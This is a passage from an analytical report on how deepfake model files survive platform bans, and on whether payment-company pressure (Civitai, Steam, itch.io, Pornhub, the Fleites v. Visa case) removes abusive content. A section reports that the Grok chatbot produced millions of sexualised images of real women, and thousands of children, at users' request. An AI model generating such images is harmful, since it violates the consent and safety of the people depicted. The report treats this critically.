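More than one file in ten may have survived. The 5,000 is a minimum, and hundreds of people in a chat group were still finding and uploading more files when the article appeared. Other copies could have been on sites that the reporter didn't check.

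The volunteers gave the files generic names such as "Test model" on Hugging Face and recorded elsewhere whom each one depicted. Searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would therefore not have turned up her LoRA, and a consent rule that relied on names in titles would not have covered it.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company did remove some, but not all, of the models whose web addresses the publication sent it in July 2025. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site still hosted many others, including tools for making sexual deepfakes of some of the best-known women in entertainment. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, though some or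 all of their files were gone.

Hugging Face's rules can be read as either allowing or forbidding the re-uploads. They prohibit sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people in it. 404 Media found nothing in them that expressly forbade a model of a real person, and noted that two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. Hawkins and colleagues quote a broader clause against content published without the consent of "the people represented", and conclude that every likeness model they found on the site probably violated it. The disagreement is about whether a file of numbers "represents" the person whose face it can produce, which Mastercard's rules also leave unclear.

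### Copies across eight sites

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) is the largest study of copying. It uses "Monet" to mean an image model whose maker advertises it for a use that model hubs prohibit or restrict. The study searched for such models on Civitai, Hugging Face, LiblibAI, ModelScope, SeaArt, Shakker, Tensor.Art and an archive that catalogues models from other sites, with data up to 31 May 2026.

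The researchers sorted everything that the written policies of the seven ordinary hubs prohibited or restricted into 17 kinds of content. They derived 99 search terms from these and ran them on each site, which turned up 42,906 candidate models. GPT-5, a language model, then read each model's title, tags, description and sample pictures. It judged that 28,948 could make images from text and that 23,947 of those advertised at least one of the 17 kinds of content. Two people checked a random sample of 500 and found that GPT-5 was 90 percent accurate on the final step.

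The total covers much more than non-consensual intimate imagery. The models fall into groups, and a model can belong to several. Only 935 of the 23,947 models were for depicting real people. Over 9,000 infringed someone's intellectual property, typically by reproducing a cartoon or game character. The biggest group, with 17,499 models, was for sexualised poses, angles and props, which only three of the seven hubs restrict. Much of this material is lawful in many countries, and some of it was allowed on the hub that hosted it.

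Wang and colleagues also counted each version of a model and each copy on another site as a separate item. It is therefore important to know what their main percentages refer to:

| What the researchers counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models for depicting real people | 935 | All 23,947 items | 3.9% |
| Items marked as copied from another site | 9,760 | All 23,947 items | 40.76% |
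| The same, leaving out the archive | 1,442 | 15,629 items on the seven hubs | 9.2% |
| Archived items banned from their original site | 997 | 8,318 items in the archive | 11.99% |
| The same banned items | 997 | All 23,947 items | 4.2% |

Copies make up 40.76 percent of the items, but the share of original models that have been copied could be higher or lower. The archive, which holds only copies by design, contributes 8,318 of the 9,760 copies. On the seven ordinary hubs, about one item in eleven came from somewhere else, but on SeaArt, 749 of the 806 items came from Civitai.

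Of the 8,318 items in the archive, 997 (11.99 percent) had disappeared from Civitai but were still accessible. This figure covers only the archive, although the study's summary gives the impression that 11.99 percent of all the models remained available after a ban. It isn't a survival rate for banned models either, since calculating one would require the total number Civitai had banned, including those nobody saved. Across the archive, 69 percent of items had a direct link to a stored copy of the file, so an entry in the catalogue doesn't always mean a working download.

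Still, 997 is a substantial number of files for one archive to keep available after Civitai removed them, and the true number is probably higher. Wang and colleagues searched for openly advertised uses, so they would have missed a model whose description avoided the obvious words.

They also report a "mass migration" from Civitai to the archive. More of the models in their data date from April 2025 than from any other month. About 62 percent of that month's models were in the archive, and 79 percent of those had arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

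The timing strongly suggests a connection, but the spike looks more like a backup of Civitai's models than a migration of their makers. Wang and colleagues infer that makers were choosing a more tolerant site. However, the archive copies from other sites, so one person with a script could have produced the spike by saving a large batch of models from Civitai. Most makers also seem to have stayed on Civitai, where 451 new models of this kind appeared in April and 446 in May.

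Some makers don't want their work copied at all. Four of them had filled the descriptions of 12 models with long strings of politically sensitive Chinese phrases that had nothing to do with the models. The makers could search for these phrases to find unauthorised copies, and the phrases might also trigger the censorship software on a strictly moderated Chinese hub, causing it to remove a copy posted there.

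### What people shared on 4chan

Two studies of 4chan show how people shared model files after the bans. Cui and colleagues, who counted synthetic sexual images there in early 2026, also collected links to models from posts and from the guides people shared. They found 4,216 working links, 1,451 of which led to models explicitly described as sexual. More than half of these, 864, were LoRAs of a particular person. These LoRAs depicted 492 people, nearly all of them famous women.

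One archive had 98.7 percent of the sexual models. Of the models shared through it, 63 percent had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded. Nearly all had started out on Civitai or Hugging Face.

That is good evidence that files often remain available after deletion, but again it doesn't show what share of them do. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so their figures could not include a deleted model that nobody had saved. People on the forum also had good reason to recommend an archive known for keeping deleted files. A random sample of everything Civitai removed might well give a much lower percentage.

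*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) covers 282,154 comments posted on a different 4chan board from 9 June to 21 November 2025. Mentions of models, LoRAs, guides and similar resources rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that Civitai's ban in May may have moved some of this sharing to 4chan.

The dates make this hard to test. Data collection began after the ban, so there is no earlier level to compare with, and June looks low partly because the data cover only 22 days of it. Tensor.Art's restrictions in July would explain a rise that summer at least as well as the ban would. The comments are more useful. People directed one another to file-sharing services, torrents and private chat groups, and the guides they reposted in each new thread led to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women. But many of those guides had gone offline by the time the researchers submitted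 their paper.

### A worked example of copying

Suppose a hobbyist uploads a LoRA of a singer to a model-sharing site, people download it 1,000 times a month for a year, and then the site deletes it. With 12,000 downloads, this invented file would be very popular. The average celebrity model in Hawkins and colleagues' data had 433 downloads, while the 100 most popular averaged about 14,300.

On the day of the deletion, downloads from the hub fall from 1,000 a month to none, and customers can no longer use the LoRA through on-site generation. But people have already downloaded the file 12,000 times (12 × 1,000), and the hub can't recall those copies. For simplicity, this example counts each download as a separate person with a copy. If 5 percent of them still use the file and make ten pictures a month each, they produce 6,000 new pictures a month (12,000 × 0.05 × 10) that the hub never sees.

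Now suppose someone puts a copy on another site, where people download it 100 times a month. That adds 1,200 copies over the next year, whereas the hub would have added 12,000, so the deletion prevents 90 percent of the year's downloads. But the total number of copies still rises, from 12,000 on the day the hub deleted the file to 13,200 a year later.

Which result matters more depends on who causes most of the harm. The deletion has helped the singer a great deal if the danger comes mainly from new users who happen to find the file, but much less if a few hundred committed users were already making most of the pictures.

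If 12,000 people watch a video on Pornhub and the site then deletes it, they can no longer play it there. Anyone who saved a copy still has it, as with the LoRA, but most viewers had no need to save one, whereas people who use a LoRA at home normally download it. A saved LoRA can also keep producing new scenes, including ones nobody had thought of when the hub deleted it, while a saved video always shows the same scene.

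### Which hosts need card payments?

In the example, everything after the deletion depends on the second site. A card network could press that site to delete its copy too, but only if the site would suffer from losing cards. The places that hold model files vary widely in this respect:

| Host | Where its money comes from | What it would lose without cards |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Sales of Buzz and memberships, some advertising, over $5 million from investors | Much of its income from customers |
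| Hugging Face | Large investors, and services sold to businesses and individuals | Mainly small subscriptions and purchases |
| LiblibAI and ModelScope | Chinese companies with mainly Chinese customers, who can pay by Alipay or WeChat Pay | Probably little |
| Volunteer archives | Unclear | Nothing directly, if they have no sales |

Civitai was unusually vulnerable to pressure from payment companies. It relied on many small purchases, and it had raised just over $5 million, according to Ghosh and colleagues. That is a modest amount for a company with the costs of running an image generator.

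Hugging Face could resist pressure from a card network much more easily than Civitai could. Transformer reports a valuation of over $4.5 billion, with Google, Amazon and Nvidia among the investors. Hugging Face gives models away and sells hosting and computing, largely to companies, which can pay by bank transfer, as Pornhub's advertisers could. Individuals do buy subscriptions by card, so a card network has some influence, but its threat would be far less serious. Much of the AI industry also uses the site for ordinary work, so a network might hesitate to threaten it over a few thousand files among more than a million models.

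The Chinese hubs can manage without Visa and Mastercard, so those companies would have little leverage over them, though Chinese regulators and payment companies could put pressure on them. LiblibAI's own policy prohibits or restricts 16 of the 17 kinds of content in Wang and colleagues' study, compared with ten for Civitai, yet the site had 1,708 of the models.

An archive that sells nothing doesn't need a bank to process card payments, so it can't be hurt by losing one. It is unclear who pays for the archive that Wang and colleagues studied, but its costs may be low because it doesn't need to store everything it lists. They traced 3,820 of its files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them in 942 collections, about four-fifths of which had no description or an empty one. The volunteers can therefore offer many files without paying for much storage, provided that Hugging Face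 doesn't delete them. Anyone who wanted to stop this would have to persuade Hugging Face to remove the files, and a payment company is poorly placed to do that.

Payments matter more where someone runs the model as a service or sells custom work. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries for the models they studied at two companies that let other businesses generate images online. Those companies need to take payments, as Civitai did. Makers also advertise paid work in their models' descriptions, where 43 percent of the outside links led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi. People can pay there for premium versions, picture sets or a LoRA made to order. A commission service advertised with one group of 668 models listed 914 completed jobs. A payment processor could interrupt these sales, and some makers might then produce less, but the free files they had used as advertisements would remain.

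### Do casual users give up?

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that controls can still help after harmful models become public, rejecting what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It mainly compares the problem to film and music piracy. Determined people can still find pirated films, but the paper cites research in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so a small obstacle may stop a lot of them.

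This is a strong argument, and the 4chan comments give it some support. In July 2025 one person complained that people had been making celebrity LoRAs privately since Civitai's ban, and that he could not find LoRAs of two women he named. Requests for help often failed too. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images got a reply with an image or file. Cui and colleagues matched faces in requests and replies on the other board and found answers to 22.6 percent of requests. The methods are too different to compare the two rates, and both probably miss some replies, but most people who asked on either board seem to have received nothing.

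The forum studies may even understate the effect of inconvenience, because people who failed to find a deleted LoRA and lost interest had no reason to post about it. Those who did post were keen enough to go to a forum, read a guide and try again. Among the few users who posted under a name on the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 71 began making images during the study, and 40 of them had earlier exchanged messages with someone who shared tools or instructions. That doesn't prove that the help led them to start, since the most interested users would also be the most likely to ask for it.

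The comparison with piracy is imperfect, though, because someone who can't find a pirated film may rent it legally, as the film company wants, but a person looking for a LoRA of an actress may pay a nudification service instead. Success would depend on how many of the people looking for these LoRAs stop altogether, and no study of the Civitai ban has followed individual users to find out.

### Tools that need only one photograph

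Deleting LoRAs of real people will also matter less if fewer people need them. Training a LoRA on someone's face takes a couple of dozen pictures, which are easier to find for an actress than for someone with few photographs online. General image editors and newer video models need only one photograph. The video models use it as the opening frame and animate the person.

Cui and colleagues found signs of this change. About 56 percent of the sexual images and videos in their 4chan data depicted people whom their software did not classify as celebrities, and 75 percent of the requests concerned such people. Among fully generated still images, SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity LoRAs, accounted for 36 percent of the images of celebrities and 18 percent of the images of other people. The difference nearly vanished in videos, where Wan, an open video model that can work from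 one photograph, was the most common source for both groups.

The celebrity-recognition software was right 88 percent of the time in a test on 100 images, and a person it failed to recognise might be a minor public figure rather than a classmate or former partner. Cui and colleagues also say that non-celebrities used to be a much smaller share, but they base this on earlier studies of sites that focused mainly on celebrities, so some of the apparent increase comes from comparing different kinds of site.

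Whatever the exact percentages, Civitai's ban removed files that each reproduced one person, usually someone famous. Private people were less likely to have had a LoRA on the site, and anyone who made one of a private person could keep it on his own computer. One 4chan user wrote in November 2025 that he had followed a guide to making LoRAs of celebrities and made one of every girl he knew. No hub had those files to delete, and tools that work from a single photograph don't create such a file at all.

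Some of these tools run in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an audit by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined widely used apps on Hugging Face and monitored requests, partly by setting up apps of its own. Of these requests, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, which is about 61 percent of all requests (0.73 × 0.83). These figures cover only the apps that AI Forensics chose to monitor. Hugging Face can switch off an app for every visitor at once, much as Pornhub could disable a video. But people can often use these apps without paying, in which case card networks have no payment to block.

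## Does payment pressure remove the content it is aimed at?

A site that depends on card payments may respond to pressure from payment companies by removing lawful material along with whatever prompted the complaint. It may also leave harmful material up because nobody in the payment system objects to it. In July 2025 two online shops removed or hid lawful computer games because of demands from their payment processors. Six months later the chatbot Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, and no payment company appears to have acted against its owner.

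### Lawful games on Steam and itch.io

Steam, Valve's online shop for computer games, is very large. Itch.io is a much smaller shop for independent developers. In April 2025 both briefly offered *No Mercy*, a game that critics called a rape simulator. Itch.io banned the game, and its developers withdrew it from Steam after Valve stopped selling it in three countries. The Australian campaign group Collective Shout then went through Steam's catalogue and found hundreds of other games it objected to. When Valve did not reply, the group turned to the payment companies.

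In a letter of 11 July, the group urged PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover, Paysafe and Japan Credit Bureau to stop processing payments on gaming platforms that "host rape, incest and child sexual abuse-themed games". 404 Media asked the letter's co-signers whether they had tried to verify its accusations, and got no answer. One co-signer, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, had lobbied the card networks about Pornhub in 2020.

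Four days after the letter, Steam changed its rules to bar content that may violate the standards of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them. Steam delisted 500 games, according to the gaming site GameGrin. On 23 July itch.io went much further and hid every game marked as not safe for work (NSFW) from its search and browsing pages. In its *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io apologised for the "sudden and disruptive" change and said its payment processors had been scrutinising the site since the campaign.

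Collective Shout's founder, Melinda Tankard Reist, said that hiding all adult games had not been the aim. But the letter had asked payment companies to cut off whole shops rather than particular games, so itch.io had good reason to protect the shop first and sort the games later. Hiding games marked as adult also penalised honest developers, because one who had correctly marked a mild romance lost the listing, while one who had left the mark off a violent game could have kept it.

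### Who demanded the removals?

Valve blamed its payment processors in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. It said they had rejected its policy, in place since 2018, of trying to sell any game that was legal to distribute, and had "specifically cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and risk to the Mastercard brand". Valve had asked to speak to Mastercard, but said that Mastercard communicated only with the processors and their acquirers.

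In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites. It wrote, "We allow all lawful purchases on our network," and added that merchants must have controls against unlawful ones.

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 forbids a merchant to submit a transaction that is illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage the company's goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. Like Mastercard's 2008 rules, it covers patently offensive products without serious artistic value, and its examples include images of non-consensual sexual behaviour and bestiality. It also covers any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell under its brand. Mastercard would not need the part about brand damage if it really allowed every lawful purchase.

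Mastercard may still be right that it never judged a game, since a network can pass a complaint on to the acquirer, as MacCarthy described. An acquirer that received Collective Shout's complaint would have known that Mastercard could fine it, and would have had little reason to defend a game about incest. Nobody has published the messages between Mastercard, the acquirers and the processors, so it is unclear whether Mastercard did more than pass on a complaint. But Valve's account of what the processors told it is believable, because Valve named a specific rule whose wording fits the games in question.

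The other companies also denied making the decision. Visa told customers by email that it does "not moderate content sold by merchants" and cannot see which goods customers buy, according to GameGrin. Stripe said that it would like to support adult material but that a banking partner had objected. Every company pointed to another one or to a general rule, so a developer whose game had disappeared had nobody to appeal to.

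Itch.io felt it had little choice. In a statement quoted in Otaku USA Magazine's *itch.io Shares Partial List of Themes Now Banned from Video Games*, it described itself as smaller than Steam in staff and sales, with "limited ability to 'push back'". Losing PayPal or Stripe would have hurt all its developers, including those who had never made an adult game.

### What came back

On 31 July, eight days after hiding its adult games, itch.io began restoring only the free ones to its search pages. It had stopped letting customers pay for adult content through Stripe "for the foreseeable future". A free game, like a free LoRA, requires no payment processing, so itch.io could list it again if it avoided the themes the site had by then banned.

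Developers could still sell adult games for card payments elsewhere. PC Gamer notes that the International Game Developers Association recommended the specialist processors Verotel and CCBill, which both accept major credit cards. The card networks' rules therefore allowed some of these games, and the mainstream processors or their banks chose to be stricter.

Neither shop seems to have published a full list of what it removed and what it later restored, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the missing games had the themes in Collective Shout's letter. On itch.io the share was probably small at first, because the shop chose which games to remove by the adult label alone.

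A shop can also change its labels and keep the content. In March 2024, after requests from Visa and Mastercard, the Japanese adult-content shop DLsite renamed some of its tags. It replaced a term for sexualised characters who look like children with the Japanese word for "chick". DLsite still suspended Visa, Mastercard and American Express payments the following month, and customers had to use a Japanese card or another method.

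### Requests that stayed up on Civitai

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties, or paid requests, from Civitai. By the site's own ratings of the example pictures, 43 percent were NSFW. Counting requests that asked for such content only in words raised the share to 48 percent. Most of these requests were for sexual material that Civitai allowed, so the percentages do not measure how well it enforced its rules.

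The 323 requests for images or models of real people are more useful for that purpose. Civitai permitted only work-safe images of real people, yet 24 of these requests were NSFW. The true number may be higher. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to find likely cases, then checked them by hand. The model could not be used on very explicit pictures, so for requests with NSFW pictures they gave it only the title and description. It would have missed any of those requests that identified the person only in a photograph.

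Civitai put a notice on some of these pages, stating that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed and telling the person depicted how to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues checked how often it appeared:

| Requests for a real person's likeness | Number | With the notice | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-safe | 299 | 256 (85.6%) | 43 |
| NSFW | 24 | 14 (58.3%) | 10 |

The notice was missing most often when the person depicted most needed it, though with only 24 cases the exact percentage means little. One likely reason is that, if Civitai relied on users to declare that a request concerned a real person, someone who wanted sexual images of her had a reason not to declare it. Ghosh and colleagues could not tell whether the site used such declarations or automatic detection.

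In August 2024, Civitai banned all requests for real people's likenesses. It moved to the payment provider Paddle that month, though there is no evidence that Paddle asked for the ban. Civitai extended the ban to the whole site in May 2025, but both safe-for-work and NSFW requests for real people's likenesses were still online when Ghosh and colleagues later wrote up their study.

An old request does less damage than a working model, and Ghosh and colleagues do not say how many old requests remained. Their data end in January 2025, so they cannot show whether people kept posting new requests after the ban. They suggest repeating the study to find out whether outside pressure produces "substantive behavioral change or merely symbolic policy updates", but nobody appears to have done so.

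A payment company could hardly have noticed any of this. Customers bought Buzz first and offered it as a reward later, so the card network saw only a purchase of credit from Civitai. The sums were also small, averaging $5.30 for work-safe requests and $6.00 for NSFW ones. If requests for real people paid the same, all 323 together were worth about $1,700 (299 × $5.30 + 24 × $6.00), although some customers arranged extra payments privately.

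### Three million images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X's users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

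The figure of three million covers 11 days and comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group. The group took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and classified them with the help of AI. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, to be sexualised and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, so many of the three million images would not be illegal everywhere, and some may have shown people who had asked for pictures of themselves.

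The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Even the low estimate is alarmingly high compared with the 118 cases of child abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed on Pornhub over three years, although those cases had met a legal test and the Grok count used a looser one.

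On 8 January X restricted Grok's image-making on the network to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that critics called this insulting and ineffective, though Conger and colleagues found that it sharply reduced the number of images. The restriction also meant that X was selling access to the feature, so payment companies that handled its subscriptions were helping to sell it. A week later, X announced that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. By then, governments in several countries had opened investigations. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

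No public report shows that Visa, Mastercard or any processor suspended X, threatened to, or opened an investigation like the one into Pornhub. They may have raised the matter privately. Elizabeth Lopatto contrasts the card companies' history of aggressive enforcement with the events on X in The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* (CSAM means child sexual abuse material). The Verge used a free account to make pictures of real people in skimpy clothing after X's new rules were supposedly in force.

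The payment companies seem to have offered no public explanation for leaving X alone. The closest is Visa's reply to a shareholder proposal, which Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) described that same month. Investors were to vote on whether Visa should report on how its payment systems might facilitate AI-generated child abuse material and deepfake pornography. Visa answered that its existing ban on illegal activity was sufficient. That reply concerned AI imagery in general and does not explain why Visa took no visible action when such images appeared on X.

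In September 2026, months after the January scandal, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing such images (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The company responded with a long statement about protecting children.

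### Why payment companies make both mistakes

A payment company decides whether to serve a merchant, and most of what it knows is about the merchant as a whole. An adult games shop therefore looks risky even if all its games are lawful, while a social network looks like an ordinary business even when one of its features is producing abuse. The charge for an X subscription, for example, doesn't show whether the subscriber wants a longer character limit or a fake nude of a classmate.

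A merchant's size also affects whether an acquirer drops it. For example, an acquirer might keep 0.3 percent of each merchant's sales and expect a content scandal to cost it $500,000 in fines and trouble. If it puts the chance of a scandal at 5 percent a year for each merchant, the expected cost is $25,000 a year per merchant. The acquirer would then drop a merchant with annual sales of $2 million, which earns it only $6,000, but keep one with sales of $1 billion, which earns it $3 million, even though the risk is the same and the larger site may be doing far more harm. In reality a scandal at a large merchant would probably cost more, but the acquirer would still lose much more revenue by dropping a large merchant than a small one.

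Size does not always protect a merchant, since Valve's processors insisted on changes even though Steam is enormous. But Valve could satisfy them by removing hundreds of games that probably made up a very small part of its sales and that campaigners had made easy to identify. X could have switched off one feature just as easily, so something else must explain why nobody in the payment system visibly asked it to.

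Several explanations are possible. Visa had a commercial interest in X because it had agreed in January 2025 to be the first partner for X Money, X's planned payment service (Fortune, 2025). Payment companies may also have been wary of offending Musk, who was powerful. Campaigners, meanwhile, directed their pressure elsewhere. Firstpost describes a coalition of women's and parents' groups that appealed to Apple and Google, which distribute X's app. Finally, the images were free until 8 January, so a payment company could at first have argued that its customers weren't buying them. None of these explanations has direct evidence, and the last no longer applied once X began to charge for the images.

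Stripe made two mistakes at once by refusing sex workers and serving AI sites where people made non-consensual pornography. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey said Stripe had banned them. The association has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Stripe's written policy. Stripe could recognise a sex worker's business from its description, whereas the operator of an AI image generator could describe it as a tool for artists.

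### Is a crude rule better than none?

There are serious arguments for broad rules. Payment Expert compares removing abusive material site by site to whack-a-mole, and notes that most online commerce passes through a few payment companies. A threat from one of these companies also works quickly. Steam acted four days after Collective Shout's letter, and itch.io acted after 12. Oregon and Virginia, by contrast, took more than ten months to bring their cases against Grok's owner, and a judgment may take years.

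Careful review also takes a lot of staff time. If a shop has 10,000 adult games and each takes 20 minutes to review, three full-time staff would need about 28 weeks (3,300 hours). A shop that may lose the ability to take payments within days cannot wait that long. PC Gamer criticises both shops for choosing the cheap and quick way, but itch.io's decision to hide everything and then review it was reasonable for a small company facing that threat. The mistake was also partly reversible, because a developer can get a listing back, even if they lose weeks of sales, whereas a woman cannot recall an intimate image that strangers have copied.

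This defence assumes that a broader rule catches more of the harm. That was roughly true on Pornhub, where lawful and abusive videos were mixed, but not across the cases of 2025 and 2026. The games on Steam and itch.io were fiction, and hiding them did not protect anyone whose photograph a stranger gave to Grok. Someone may still think that games about rape encourage contempt for women and that shops should not sell them, but preventing that contempt is a different aim from stopping non-consensual intimate imagery and needs its own evidence.

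Civitai's ban on models of real people is a better example of a crude but sensible rule. It removed harmless fan art, and the site enforced it imperfectly, but moderators can apply it without guessing what each user intends to make. It also covers the files that people used to make sexual images of actresses. Civitai's earlier bans on lawful themes such as hypnosis had no such connection to the people depicted.

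## Who can push payment companies to act, and who can restrain them?

Visa had plenty of warning about Pornhub before it suspended the site in December 2020. PayPal dropped Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in November 2019. Anti-trafficking campaigners listed Visa among the companies that processed payments for pornography sites, and sent it letters and emails about abuse videos. Visa replied that it had to stay neutral towards lawful business to keep commerce flowing freely. All this comes from a lawsuit that Serena Fleites, one of the victims, later brought against Visa and MindGeek.

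Visa had a financial incentive to stay neutral as long as nobody could hold it responsible for MindGeek's conduct. Victims, public officials and campaigners have all tried to hold it responsible. American law limits what the officials may do, but it places very few limits on a payment company's decision to drop a lawful business.

### What Fleites says Visa did

In 2014, when Fleites was 13, her boyfriend pressured her into making a sexual video and posted it on Pornhub without her knowledge. It had 400,000 views by the time she found it. She wrote to MindGeek, pretending to be her mother, and the company took weeks to remove the video. Other users had already saved and re-uploaded it, and one copy reached 2.7 million views. When she complained about the copies, MindGeek asked her for photographs to prove that she was the child in them. She and 33 anonymous plaintiffs sued in June 2021.

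Fleites's main claim against Visa uses the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act, an American law that lets victims of sex trafficking sue not only the trafficker but anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture, or who conspires to do so. She alleges that Visa knew MindGeek was making money from videos of child abuse and agreed to keep processing its payments. Visa replied that Pornhub was free to watch. But MindGeek ran advertisements beside her video, and advertisers could pay with Visa cards.

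On 29 July 2022, Judge Cormac Carney of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claim that Visa had benefited from taking part in the venture, but allowed the conspiracy claim to go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss*, 2022). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Carney did not decide whether Visa had done anything wrong.

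Visa argued that the harm came from the men who made the videos and from MindGeek, and that Fleites was only assuming Visa could have changed MindGeek's behavior. Carney pointed to December 2020, when Visa suspended MindGeek and MindGeek removed about 80 percent of its videos, as evidence that Visa could have acted sooner. He described Visa as "standing at and controlling the valve" while blaming the spill on whoever held the hose.

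Carney had less support for his inference that much of the removed material was child abuse or suspected child abuse. MindGeek had selected the videos by whether it had verified the uploader, and nobody knows how many were abusive. His argument about Visa's influence doesn't depend on that inference.

Visa warned that the theory would "upend the financial and payment industries". *Fleites v. MindGeek Contemplates Significant Expansion of Collateral Liability* (Manne, Stout and Sperry, 2022) raised a similar objection for the International Center for Law & Economics, whose brief Carney found unpersuasive. He stressed that his ruling concerned "an immense, well known, and highly visible business" that Visa allegedly knew was profiting from child abuse. He wasn't asking Visa to inspect billions of separate payments. Six days after the ruling, Visa and Mastercard suspended MindGeek's advertising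 arm, although no court had found either company liable.

### When does serving a bad client become a conspiracy?

In September 2025, a new judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed every claim against Visa but let the plaintiffs rewrite some of them. The law firm Buchalter's summary, *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), explains that under Hsu's ruling, Visa joined a conspiracy only if it knew of the illegal aim, agreed to join in, and intended to further it.

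Hsu accepted that Fleites had plausibly alleged Visa's knowledge, based on its own checks, the publicity and the campaigners' reports. But he thought the rest of her complaint described only a routine payment service. In his view, Visa had not adapted its service to help with illegal videos, and its influence over MindGeek did not show that the two companies wanted the same thing. Carney had treated that influence as an important reason to keep Visa in the case.

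In December 2025 the plaintiffs filed a new version of their complaint with more specific allegations. It alleged that Visa had agreed to help MindGeek make illegal conduct less visible, and that Visa and its member banks had sometimes suggested changes to words and descriptions connected with illegal content. On 9 July 2026 Hsu decided that this was enough to keep Visa in the lawsuit. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, he reasoned that Visa had allegedly "singled out a particular merchant" and advised it on ways to escape regulators' attention.

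Hsu also let a claim under California's unfair competition law proceed and permanently dismissed a civil conspiracy claim, according to Payments Dive's *Visa loses bid to dismiss porn lawsuit*. On 22 July he refused Visa's request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers over allegations that Visa called baseless. Both sides then asked him to give Visa until 8 September to respond to the lawsuit. More than five years after Fleites sued, the court had not begun to decide whether her accusations against Visa were true.

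MindGeek's lenders fared better in court than Visa. Companies belonging to Colbeck, a hedge fund, arranged loans to MindGeek in 2011 and 2013, allegedly at more than 20 percent interest. The plaintiffs argued that lenders who had studied the business so closely must have known about the abuse. Hsu disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), ruling that it was not enough to finance MindGeek and receive general reports about it. The plaintiffs had not identified a single report or message from which Colbeck would have learned of the alleged conspiracy, and Colbeck had no relationship with the people who uploaded the videos.

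Survivors have had more success against the site itself. A federal judge has given preliminary approval to a $120 million settlement between the companies behind Pornhub and survivors in California and Alabama, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

### What a cautious bank might learn from the case

The 2026 ruling gives payment companies a reason to be careful when advising a troubled client. Suppose a compliance officer at an acquiring bank finds that a model hub has a search tag suggesting child abuse. If she only tells the hub to rename the tag, the files stay up under a more innocent word, which is close to what the plaintiffs accuse Visa of arranging. The Japanese shop DLsite renamed tags this way in 2024 after requests from Visa and Mastercard, though its material was fictional. The officer could insist that the hub investigate and delete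 the files, but she would then have to check that it did. Ending the contract would be the safest choice for the bank and the least work.

Riverfront Times warns that processors may apply this reasoning to all adult content and drop small, lawful creators, who already face sudden account closures. It offers no evidence that the ruling has had that effect so far, but the concern is reasonable because a small creator earns a processor too little to justify even a modest legal risk.

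The case probably offers much less to victims of AI-generated images. The trafficking law covers people whom someone has caused to take part in a commercial sex act. A man who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude has harmed her, but he has not caused her to take part in such an act. She would probably need a different law to sue the card network that served the nudification site he used.

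### The letter from 47 attorneys general

Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, can sue companies on the public's behalf. On 22 August 2025, a bipartisan group of 47 attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sexual deepfakes. They sent a similar letter to the main search engines.

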